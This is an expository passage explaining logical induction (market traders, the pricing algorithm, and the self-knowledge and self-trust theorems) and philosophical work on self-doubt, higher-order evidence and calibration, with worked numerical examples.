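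### What counts as beating the market

Some tickets never pay out, because some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. *Logical Induction* therefore values a trader's cash and tickets each day under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the sentences proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader of the permitted kind exploits the market.

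Suppose a reasoner's credence in 1 + 1 = 2 is stuck at 0.5, and a trader buys one ticket on it every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could lose before then is $4.50. From day 10 onwards every ticket is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever, and the reasoner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process will eventually prove "φ or ψ" but will never prove φ or ψ individually. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", the tickets are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

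A trader here may risk a limited amount for the chance of unlimited gains, whereas a Dutch book has to guarantee a profit. This difference repairs Demski's argument that credences must settle down, which failed because a credence that has fallen might not rise again. A trader that buys one ticket below 40 cents, and sells it above 60 cents before buying another, can lose at most 40 cents. If the credence keeps swinging between below 40% and above 60% forever, the trader gains at least 20 cents each time, and its total gains have no limit. An inductor's credence in every sentence must therefore converge. The limit on holdings is essential, because a trader that bought 10 tickets, then 100, then 1,000 would have no limit on its possible losses.

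Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties one might want in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic, including calibration, introspection and self-trust. They designed logical inductors so that a program can calculate the credences and nobody can exploit them in practice. The other ten properties follow from these two.

### How the algorithm finds each day's prices

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the algorithm must choose prices at which those orders make almost no profit. It does this in four steps.

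1. It lists the traders by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit of the permitted kind. A program that runs out of time places no order that day. Every permitted trader appears somewhere on the list, and the kth one starts trading on day k.
2. It gives each trader a budget. There is a copy of every trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The algorithm shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than what remains of its budget, so a copy that has lost nearly everything can hardly affect prices.
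3. It combines all the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, which is the most the firm can ever lose.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be.

To see why such prices exist, we can adjust each price by adding the number of tickets the firm would buy or subtracting the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1 if the result would fall outside that range. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm trades only to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

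For example, suppose that only two copies are trading in a sentence. At price p, one orders 0.8 − p tickets and has weight 1/2. The other orders 0.4 − p tickets and has weight 1/4. The firm's total order is

1/2 × (0.8 − p) + 1/4 × (0.4 − p) = 0.5 − 0.75p

which is zero when p is 2/3. At that price, the first copy buys exactly as much as the second sells. The price is closer to 0.8 than to 0.4 because the first copy has more weight.

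To prove that the algorithm works, suppose some trader could exploit these prices. Its possible losses are limited, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades, and that copy's possible gains are unlimited. The firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so its possible gains are unlimited too. But the firm can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds $1, so no trader can exploit the prices.

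The 2013 theorem also relied on a fixed point, but it needed an exact one covering every sentence at once. In logical induction, the firm trades in only finitely many sentences each day and an approximate fixed point is enough, so a program can find one by trying different sets of prices in turn.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

The theorems about self-knowledge depend on two more general results. The first concerns a sequence of provable sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly, even if their proofs are extremely long. An inductor's credence Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. From some day on, it gives each φₙ a high credence by day n, perhaps centuries before the deductive process proves the sentence. If it kept giving these sentences credences below 0.9, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents and start again. *Logical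 Induction* compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

The second result is called preemptive learning. If, for every n, the inductor's credence in φₙ reaches at least 0.7 sometime after day n, then for large n it is already about 0.7 or more on day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying tickets cheaply and selling them back at the higher price.

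### Knowing its own credences

The inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its credences. One such sentence might say that its credence in φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7. The deductive process can eventually settle this by running the program, and a trader can already see the price of φₙ on day n. If that price is 65 cents and the sentence about it is cheap, the trader buys the sentence. The inductor therefore has to learn what its own credences are. For any limits a and b:

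- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

δₙ is a margin around the limits and εₙ is the remaining error, and both shrink to zero as n grows. The 2013 system was certain of such facts from the start, whereas an inductor only becomes nearly certain of them. The argument also assumes the inductor always trades at its credences. Zollman and Dorst's non-introspective agent could stay ignorant of her own credences only because her actions did not reliably reveal them.

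An inductor can also face a paradoxical sentence like π from the previous section. Let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, my credence in χₙ is below 0.8". *Logical Induction* proves that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8. A trader could profit from any price clearly above or below 80 cents, just as the bookmaker did with π, so the price ends up too close to 80 cents for any trader to predict which side it will fall on. A trader with a quick method for picking out days when the price was more than 80% likely to fall below 80 cents could profit by buying on those days. The proportion of days so far on which χₙ is true keeps returning to about 80%, though it may drift away in between.

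### Agreeing in advance with a later self

Let m be a later day that depends on n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. The theorem called "no expected net update" is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n and ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. It is the expectation form of the reflection principle. A more general version replaces the credence in φₙ with an estimate of any quantity Xₙ between 0 and 1:

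Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

To calculate an expectation on day n, the inductor averages its credences that the quantity is above 0, above 1/n, above 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results, could give a total above 1, because an inductor that has not yet learned that a quantity has only one value might assign high probability to several different values.

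The proof starts with day m. By then the inductor knows its own credences for that day, so its credence in φₙ matches its expectation of that credence. By preemptive learning, the two also match on day n. Otherwise, a trader could buy the cheaper one on day n, sell the more expensive one, and profit by reversing both trades on day m. The trader has to recognize day m when it arrives, so the theorem requires that a program can compute m from n in time polynomial in m.

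An inductor agrees with its later credences because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference, whatever caused the credences to change. So, unlike the doctor with her laboratory results, it doesn't need a list of the thoughts it might have between day n and day m.

### Self-trust and its soft edge

The expectation form misses errors that cancel each other out. The self-trust theorem (Theorem 4.12.4 of *Logical Induction*) catches more of them. Roughly, it says that

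Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≥ p

This holds even if the inductor now thinks φₙ unlikely. The exact statement replaces the condition "my later credence exceeds p" with a weight w:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w)

The term 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The weight is 0 if the later credence is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δₙ, and rises linearly in between. For example, if p is 0.95 and δₙ is 0.02, a later credence of 0.96 has weight 0.5, and one of 0.97 or more has weight 1.

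The reasoner with the large number fails the exact version of this test, as it did the rough one. With these values, w is 1 after the verdict "prime" and 0 otherwise. The left side is its credence that the verdict is "prime" and the number is prime, which is 0.40. The right side is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. An inductor might make this mistake about one number, but it could not keep making it over an infinite sequence of numbers.

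The condition needs a soft edge because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ now be the sentence "On day m, my credence in φₙ will be below 0.5". On day n, the inductor would give the following answers if it were told various facts about that later credence:

| What it is told about its later credence in φₙ | Truth of φₙ | Its credence in φₙ |
|---|---|---|
| It will be below 0.5 | True | Close to 1 |
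| It will be exactly 0.5 | False | Very low |
| It will be 0.5 or more | False | Very low |
| It will be extremely close to 0.5 | Could be either | About 0.5 |

If the later credence is exactly 0.5, it is not below 0.5, so φₙ is false. The inductor can infer this, so it is right not to adopt 0.5 as its own credence. If the inductor knows only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it cannot tell whether that credence will be below 0.5, and 0.5 is a reasonable answer.

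A version of the theorem with a sharp condition would therefore be false. It would require the inductor to give φₙ a credence of at least 0.5 on the supposition that its later credence will be 0.5 or more, when the right answer is close to 0. The soft edge avoids this by giving nearly equal later credences nearly equal weight. If p is 0.49 and δₙ is 0.005, every later credence of 0.495 or more has full weight. This includes values just below 0.5, which make φₙ true, and values just above, which make it false. The inductor considers these two cases about equally likely, so its weighted credence in φₙ is about 0.5, above the required 0.49.

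If p is exactly 0.5, the weight is above zero only when φₙ is false, so the left side is close to zero. The theorem then holds only because the right side is also close to zero. If the later credence exceeds 0.5, the excess is such a tiny fraction of δₙ that the weight is close to zero.

The inductor thus violates the full reflection principle, which would require a credence of 0.5 in φₙ given a later credence of exactly 0.5. It can improve on its later self's credence because it is given the exact value of that credence, which the later self cannot determine exactly in time to use. *Evidence* defends a similar condition, which epistemologists call Trust. A later section covers it.

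### What the theorems leave out

All of these results describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they guarantee nothing about any particular day. If someone replaced an inductor's credences for the first million days with nonsense, the inductor would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the inductor's credence would stay within that margin of 1. Someone could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, checking whether the credence was ever outside a margin after the day calculated for it. An inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1, so the check would eventually find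 such a case. One of the two searches would therefore always end, giving a general method for deciding what is provable, which is impossible.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice. It tests each candidate set of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm is trading, and even 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. It cannot focus on a particular conjecture, because it has no method for choosing what to compute next. *Logical Induction* presents it as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but practical methods in statistics and machine learning use the same idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones.

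An inductor's trust in its later self also doesn't make that later self right about a particular question. For example, a sequence of sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with every sentence in a group saying that the same extremely remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner with no way to predict these digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5, and it has no reason to expect that credence to rise rather than fall before it can calculate the digit. But if the digit for a group of a billion is even, the reasoner will have given a credence of only 0.5 to a billion true sentences.

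An inductor has a good record in the long run. If it assigns a credence of about 0.8 infinitely often in a sequence of decidable claims, and the proportion of those claims that are true converges, the limit will be about 80%. The theorems also show that its errors average out to zero on questions where it can learn each answer before assessing the next question. These results give an outside observer some reason to trust it too. But they concern averages over infinite sequences, so they may be of little help to a person with one important question.

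Self-trust also covers only the credences the inductor's own program would calculate, so it does not extend to a computer that runs the program incorrectly or to a later self that has taken LSQ.

### When should one inductor trust another?

In a 2026 research programme, Demski uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI. Demski wants to know when one inductor should trust the other, in order to work out when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Demski starts with the simpler case of an agent's trust in itself, which is already difficult.

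The programme's description poses this question but gives no theorem that answers it. *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 post about the same approach, reports that AI models have made it easier to keep making progress, and describes the work as translating existing results. It also mentions a second reason for asking the question, that people may have to give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers themselves. Earlier work on trust between agents includes the tiling theorems, which a later section covers.

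The self-trust proof does not extend to two inductors without further assumptions. In the proof, when today's price is too low, a trader can buy a ticket and sell it back to the same inductor at the later price. If the human inductor's price is lower than the AI inductor's later price, the trader cannot make the human inductor buy the ticket back at the AI inductor's price.

The human inductor could still learn from the AI inductor's record. Suppose it can see the AI inductor's credences in a long series of claims, and the deductive process later settles those claims. If the AI inductor is usually more accurate, traders can profit by betting in line with its credences, and the human inductor's credences will move towards the AI inductor's. This works only for claims that the deductive process eventually settles. For a claim that can be neither proved nor disproved, the criterion keeps an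 inductor's final credence away from 0 and 1 but doesn't otherwise fix it. Two inductors could therefore disagree about such a claim forever without either being exploitable.

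## Doubting and correcting one's own credences

A logical inductor comes to trust itself over an endless series of questions, but the doctor who diagnosed an embolism after 36 hours without sleep has one patient and a specific reason to distrust her judgment. Someone who will take LSQ tonight doubts only a credence she will hold later, whereas the doctor doubts one she holds now, which is harder to do coherently.

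### Why coherence seems to forbid self-doubt

An anti-expert about a claim either believes it although it is false or fails to believe it although it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Roy Sorensen with the observation that a consistent person who knows her own beliefs cannot think she is an anti-expert. If she believes it will rain, she knows that she believes it, so to think she is an anti-expert she would have to think it will stay dry, which she denies. If she doesn't believe it will rain, she knows that too, so to think she is an anti-expert she would have to believe it will rain, which she doesn't.

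Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits on how far anyone can reasonably consider herself mistaken about a subject. They distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable (it tracks the truth poorly) from learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong). For example, a person whose hunches about share prices are wrong 90% of the time should bet against them. She can then accept that her hunches are anti-reliable, because they are no longer her considered opinion.

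This obstacle applies even to mild self-doubt. Before it starts work, the reasoner with the large number assigns probability 0.15 to ending up confident of the wrong verdict. Once it has a credence of 0.99 that the number is prime, and knows that it has this credence, it can be confidently wrong only if the number is composite. It assigns that probability 0.01, so it can no longer assign probability 0.15 to being confidently wrong.

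The general rule is the reflection principle with no time between the two credences:

P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) = x

A coherent reasoner with perfect introspection automatically satisfies this rule for its actual credence. It is already certain that its credence in q is x, so supposing so changes nothing. Yet the doctor seems to break the rule, because she thinks an embolism is less likely than her present credence suggests.

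Egan and Elga advise someone with evidence of her own anti-expertise to change her mind about the question and not to think of herself as an anti-expert. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush asks what reason this person would then have to change her mind. If she thinks only that she used to be an anti-expert, she has no reason to doubt what she believes now. Roush thinks the person has three options, all bad: she can admit that she is unreliable and be incoherent, revise her belief without a reason, or ignore the evidence.

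Egan and Elga discuss a man who learns that his memory for students' names is getting worse. He had been 99% sure that a certain student was Sarah, and the news should lower his credence to perhaps 90%. If he then hears someone call her Kate, and this is 20 times as likely when her name isn't Sarah, a credence of 99% would fall to 83%, but a credence of 90% would fall to 31%. Roush replies that the example shows how he should treat further evidence after he has lowered his credence to 90%, but not why he should lower it.

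Part of Roush's objection can be answered. A reasoner that conditionalizes does not have to disapprove of its own credence before changing it. If the man's credence that the student was Sarah, given such news about his memory, was already 0.90, he moves to 0.90 as soon as he hears the news. But coherence alone doesn't determine the 0.90, so he needs some rule for choosing it.

One could also deny that reasoners must know their own credences. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that people can be badly wrong about their beliefs without being open to a sure loss. If a belief is a disposition to act, someone who sincerely disavows racism may still have racist beliefs that affect which job applicants she picks. This weakens the argument that self-doubt is incoherent, but it doesn't help the doctor much, because she must know roughly what her credence is to correct it. Bommarito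 (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, resists the conclusion that self-doubt is incoherent for real people, and describes cases in which people are more rational because they think of themselves as anti-experts.

### Deferring to an ideally rational credence

The doctor can avoid the contradiction by comparing her credence with someone else's. Let R(q) be the credence that an ideally rational person with the same evidence would have in q. The proposed rule is

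P(q | R(q) = x) = x

The doctor can now have a credence of 0.95, know that she has it, and think that an ideal reasoner's would be 0.7. She isn't contradicting herself, because P and R are different credences, but she has a reason to revise hers.

Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, calls a general form of this rule Rational Reflection. If you think the rational credence in rain is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, your own should be 80%. The rule also explains what is wrong with Joe, who is certain that he should be 99% confident of rain but is only 1% confident. He says it will stay dry even though he agrees that the storm clouds and falling pressure strongly support rain.

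An ideal reasoner may not know that it is ideal. Elga imagines Bill, a perfectly rational pilot. Ground control warns Bill that there is a 99% chance that his air is about to lose oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. The air stays normal and his credences remain rational, but he should doubt that they are rational until someone tells him that the air is normal.

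Rational Reflection does not allow this. Suppose you think that a set of credences P′ might be ideal. Under the rule, your credence in any claim, given that P′ is ideal, must equal the credence that P′ assigns to it. Given that P′ is ideal, your credence that P′ is ideal is 1, so P′ must also assign probability 1 to the claim that P′ is ideal. The same holds for every candidate, including Bill's credences, but Bill should not be certain that his credences are ideal.

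An example in Dorst (2020), *Higher-Order Evidence*, shows where the rule goes wrong. Suppose you read an argument for some policy. If the argument is good, you should be 80% confident that it is good. If it is bad, that will be hard to tell, so you should still be 40% confident that it is good. Now suppose you learn that the rational credence is 80%. You should then be certain that the argument is good, rather than 80% confident, because only a good argument would make that credence rational.

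Elga's amended principle, New Rational Reflection, takes account of this:

P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q | P′ is ideal)

He compares the candidates to a panel of advisors, one of whom is the true expert. If you learn that the expert is Sherlock, you should adopt the opinions he would have if he were told this, rather than his current opinions, since he may not know that he is the expert. Bill can satisfy this principle and remain unsure of himself.

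But New Rational Reflection permits some strange combinations of credences. For example, Dorst describes a clock with a single hand and no markings, which points to one of twelve positions. After a glance, you should divide your credence equally between the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, you should be 2/3 confident that it is at an odd number, and if it is at 3, only 1/3 confident. The rational credence always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd, and you can work this out before you look.

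Dorst prefers a stronger condition called Trust. In its simplest form, Trust requires that if you learn that the rational credence in a claim is at least t, your own credence be at least t. The clock example violates this condition, because if you learned that the rational credence in "odd" was at least 2/3, you would know that the number was even. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, thinks that Elga's clock example gives no reason to abandon Rational Reflection, because ideal agents make random errors but not systematic ones. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, also keeps Rational Reflection. He accepts that a rational person is always certain what she should believe, and argues that she can still respond to evidence about her reasoning.

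The doctor can't work out from any of these principles how much to lower her credence, because she has no ideally rational colleague to ask. According to the encyclopedia, researchers can measure how often people are right, but would have difficulty finding enough maximally rational people to study.

### Evidence about one's own thinking

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has reasoned. The encyclopedia's main example, taken from David Christensen, is a pilot who works out in flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport 50 miles beyond her planned destination. She then sees that she is at 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment and that people rarely notice at first.

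The altimeter reading gives a reason to doubt the result only to the person doing the calculation at that altitude. A colleague on the ground who made the same calculation from the same readings would have no such reason. Unlike a leak from the tank, the altimeter reading isn't evidence about the fuel. It also differs from the discovery that a red-looking cloth is under a red light, which anyone who sees the cloth has to take into account.

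The pilot might keep both her belief about the fuel and her view that the instrument readings support it. Richard Feldman thinks this can be reasonable, for instance when the calculation was correct. She might instead give up both. Or she might keep believing she has enough fuel while doubting that the readings support this, which is called level-splitting.

Evidence that one has reasoned irrationally usually suggests that one has also reasoned unreliably, but Dorst shows that reasoning can have one fault without the other. Trusting a textbook full of fabrications can be rational but unreliable, while believing every word of an apparent crackpot who can in fact see the future is reliable but irrational. The rules that follow are about reliability, which is easier to check.

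### What should Anton and Ana believe?

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test these rules on Anton, an anesthesiologist who must choose between dose A and dose B. He studies complicated medical evidence and becomes highly confident that B is right, as the evidence strongly indicates. Then Sam, the hospital's chef, confesses to having put mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary dried porcini, but neither man has any reason to suspect this. Anton's colleague Ana, who misjudged the same evidence and became confident of dose A, hears the same confession.

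Under guess calibration, a rule that Roger White discussed in 2009, your credence in your conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of such a conclusion before you reached it. So Anton should be 60% confident of B, and Ana 60% confident of A. Sliwa and Horowitz object that the rule treats them as equally rational, although only Anton read the evidence correctly. Even someone who misreads evidence that makes a claim 80% likely, and ends up 80% confident that the claim is false, would satisfy the rule if she had no reason to doubt herself.

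Under their own rule, evidential calibration, your credence in the answer the evidence favours should equal the expected reliability of your guess. Both doctors should then be 60% confident of B. This preserves the difference between them, but Ana cannot follow the rule, because the mistake that led her to A also prevents her from seeing that she should give the 60% to B.

The problem is worse in mathematics. The digits of a large number determine whether it is prime, so if the number is composite, evidential calibration requires the reasoner to favour "composite" even when its quick method returns "prime". Only someone who already knew the answer could follow this requirement, although an observer could use it to assess the reasoner's performance.

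| View | Anton, who judged that B is right | Ana, who judged that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the mushrooms | Highly confident of B | Should be highly confident of B |
| Guess calibration | 60% confident of B | 60% confident of A |
| Evidential calibration | 60% confident of B | Should be 60% confident of B |
| Level-splitting | Highly confident of B, 60% confident that the evidence supports B | Should have the same credences as Anton |

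Evidential calibration also ignores how strong the evidence is. Under this view, Anton should be 60% confident in his conclusion whether the patient's records alone would justify 70% or 99% confidence. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this by pointing out that a mathematical claim has the strongest possible support, yet evidence that you are thinking poorly undermines a long calculation as easily as any other reasoning.

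Their rule conflicts with Rational Reflection. Suppose Anton follows evidential calibration and knows that it is correct. The rational credence in B is 0.6 if the evidence favours B and 0.4 if it favours A. He is 60% confident that it favours B, so the average of the credences he thinks might be rational is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Anton's credence is 0.6, so he thinks it may be too high and is certainly not too low. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this, and Dorst's policy argument suggests that they can, because if Anton learned that 0.6 was the rational credence in B, he would know that the evidence favoured B, and so that B was right.

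### Recalibrating the large number

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, starts from a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true when a particular person has a particular credence in it. Her rule is

P(q | my credence in q is x, and q has objective probability y when my credence is x) = y

Her argument uses the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that anyone who knows the objective probability of a claim should adopt it as their credence. Suppose a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns that identifications made with that much confidence in similar conditions are right 70% of the time. The objective probability that she has the right man is therefore 70%, and by Lewis's principle her credence should be 70% too. The rule can also raise a credence if people in her position tend to be underconfident. Ana can follow it because it starts from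 the conclusion she actually reached.

Whether a number is prime isn't a matter of chance, so the objective probability must be a frequency among similar numbers. The reasoner's calibration curve has two points, so Roush's rule changes its credence from 0.99 to 0.80 after the verdict "prime" and from 0.01 to 0.10 after "composite". The reasoner would have reached the same corrected credences by conditionalizing on its verdict, so they average to its present credence of 0.45 and satisfy the reflection principle.

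A single reliability figure would not have done this. The reasoner's verdicts are right 85% of the time overall, so using that figure for both verdicts would move its credence to 0.85 or 0.15, and the average would still be 0.50. The encyclopedia's notes make the general point that a person's reliability when she concludes q may differ from her reliability when she concludes the opposite.

If the reasoner is unsure of its calibration curve, it can average over the possibilities. For example, if it thinks its "prime" verdicts are equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, it should have credence 0.80 that such a verdict is right.

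Roush describes her rule as a form of conditionalization, and this limits when a reasoner can apply it. Suppose that its credence in q is 0.99, and that it would be 0.80 given some news about its reliability. Its credence that q is false is then 0.01, and would be 0.2 given the news. The probability that the news is true and q is false is 0.2 times the probability of the news, and it can't exceed 0.01. The reasoner must therefore have considered the news unlikely before learning it, with a probability of at most 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%.

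The reasoner with the large number already knew its record. If it has slipped into a credence of 0.99 and is still nearly certain of that record, conditionalizing on the record again will barely change its credence. It has to return to the 0.80 it settled on before it started. Roush is right that the reasoner can believe that its credence is 0.99 and that claims it holds with that credence are true 80% of the time without breaking any law of probability, provided it isn't completely certain what its credence is. But it does violate the Principal Principle, and it still needs its earlier judgment to correct that.

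### Does the correcting ever stop?

A reasoner corrects its credence by reasoning further, and that reasoning may also be faulty. After moving from 0.99 to 0.80, it could ask how reliable it is when its credence is 0.80, move again, and continue without end. Roush compares this to chronic second-guessing, which psychologists associate with indecision, anxiety and low self-esteem, though not with lower intelligence.

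Her answer is that each new correction needs new evidence. To check the corrected credence, the reasoner should look at numbers for which it began at 0.99 and then moved to 0.80, not numbers for which its first credence was 0.80. Each further correction requires a more specific set of past cases, and the reasoner will soon run out of them. On this account, chronic second-guessers wrongly assume that they are asking the same question each time and that they have evidence to answer it.

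In the simplest case, the process stops after one correction. If the reasoner has corrected every "prime" verdict in the same way, the second check uses the same cases as the first. The result is 0.80 again, so the reasoner makes no further correction.

This answer assumes that the reasoner can assess its own record properly. If the mushrooms also affected Anton's ability to estimate his reliability, and his ability to judge those estimates, he would have no sound judgment to start from. Sliwa and Horowitz leave this case as a puzzle for every view on which higher-order evidence matters. They find it plausible that rationality requires nothing definite of Anton in this case.

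### Believing what the evidence supports anyway

Some philosophers think that Anton should stay highly confident of dose B. Brian Weatherson holds that people should believe what their evidence supports, even when they receive evidence that they have failed to do so. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that there could be a fully general rule for giving way to self-doubt. Such a rule would have to guide people who have evidence that they are not following the rules, and she argues that attempts to state one lead to paradox.

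On this view, Anton can also admit that he is probably in no state to judge the evidence, because his patient's dose and his own competence are different subjects. Horowitz, according to the encyclopedia, argues against applying this view to the pilot. If the pilot stays sure she has enough fuel while thinking her readings don't support this, she must suppose she reached the truth by luck. If hypoxia kept her confident, she must even think she was lucky to have it.

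Anton could also build himself a false track record. Suppose he chooses doses for 20 patients and is highly confident each time. He then counts about 20 right answers, whereas a doctor who is right 60% of the time should expect 12 and would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting all 20 right. He concludes that the mushrooms had no effect on him, although he has not checked a single answer. Under evidential calibration, he would be only 60% confident of each dose and would expect to have about 12 right, so he could not draw that conclusion. This is a strong objection, because people should not be able to establish their own reliability just by agreeing with themselves.

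Weatherson's view is more plausible as an account of what the evidence supports than as advice. Anton's records do support B, but he cannot tell his situation from Ana's.

Miriam Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* raises a problem for those who think that Anton, and the pilot in the following example, should lower their credences. A cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia is 50% confident that she could reach Los Angeles without refuelling. She reads her instruments, reasons correctly, and becomes confident that she could. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia, and that pilots with hypoxia judge such readings no better than chance. The usual view is that she should return to 50%.

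Before she boarded, however, she would not have thought that the state of her brain affected how far a plane could fly with a given set of readings. If the readings made Los Angeles 95% likely to be within reach, her earlier credences would also make it 95% likely given both the readings and the hypoxia. So if she conditionalizes, she should ignore the warning. She would also have expected a credence of 0.95 to score about 0.05, and a return to 0.5 to score 0.25, on the squared-distance score from Huttegger's argument, where lower is better.

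Those scores apply only if the pilot can carry out the plan. If hypoxia makes her misread the instruments half the time, she will sometimes be 95% confident of the wrong answer, and her expected score rises to about 0.45. Returning to a credence of 0.5 is then much better. Her earlier credences support ignoring the warning only if they leave out the chance that she will fail to carry out the plan.

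Schoenfield considers whether the pilot could treat her judgment as an instrument. This works for eyesight: if you are 50% confident that a wall is red, see it as red, and then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, you should go back to 50%. For the same reasoning to apply to the pilot, she must start out unsure what the readings support, so that her judgment can count as evidence about it. But if her initial credences were ideally rational, they already made Los Angeles highly likely given those readings, which leaves no room for her to be unsure what the readings support. Schoenfield concludes that the approach fails if the pilot is supposed to be uncertain about what is rational, and suggests a model of these cases without that uncertainty.

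The example of the large number fits such a model. The reasoner can treat its own verdict as an instrument reading, without needing an opinion about what an ideal reasoner would believe. The drawback is that its initial credence of 0.45 cannot be ideal, since the digits already determine the answer.

### Is it wise to be modest as a habit?

A person who knows that people are often overconfident might lower all her credences a little, or side with the experts whenever she disagrees with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues against this habit in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His best-known example is his agreement with critics of the Bank of Japan, who thought its monetary policy was too tight, although the bank's staff knew far more economics than he did. He advises people to spend most of their effort on the question itself, to make bets and learn from the results, and to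 worry less about whether someone like them is entitled to an opinion. He also complains that people can usually find a reference class that gives the answer they want.

*Against Modesty's Bailey* separates two claims that defenders of modesty tend to conflate. The first is that other people's opinions are evidence. It does not establish the second, which is that you may not give your own view more weight than theirs, or differ much from the experts, unless you can name specific information they lack.

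Roush reaches a related conclusion about two friends who divide a restaurant bill. One is 90% sure that each share is $45, and the other is 90% sure that it is $43. The two answers cannot both have an objective probability above one half, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. She concludes that rationality requires no particular response until the friends have more information. A record of how often each is right when they disagree would be enough. If each is right 80% of the time, independently, and they never make the same mistake, each answer has a probability of about 44% once they disagree.

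The calibration rules support Yudkowsky's objection to a blanket discount, since the fact that people make mistakes doesn't show which way to correct a credence or by how much. Someone whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time becomes less accurate if she cuts them to 70%, and her expected squared-distance score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. But the doctor's lack of sleep is specific evidence about her own judgment. If she responds by concentrating harder on the test results, she will still be relying on the judgment she has reason to doubt.

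### How well calibrated are people?

To measure calibration, researchers ask people many questions, record their confidence, and count how often they are right. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between two answers and state the odds that they had chosen correctly. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply.

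Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked students for ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. About 20 of 1,000 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, and 426 did. Feedback reduced the miss rate but left it far above 2%. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, have done much better at predicting rain.

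People can't all apply the same correction from these figures, because calibration curves vary with a person's profession, traits and circumstances, and with the questions researchers choose. For example, most people can usually tell which of two cities is further north by picking the colder one. But if a quiz consists of pairs like Rome and New York, where Rome is warmer but slightly further north, the same people will look badly overconfident.

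A good calibration score can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* give the example of a forecaster who uses the annual frequency of rain as each day's forecast. The forecasts will be well calibrated but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. The notes also cite a 1982 result by Philip Dawid that coherence does not allow a forecaster to revise its forecasts on the grounds that a finite record suggests miscalibration, however strongly. Roush avoids this restriction by treating the record as evidence about a separate, objective probability.

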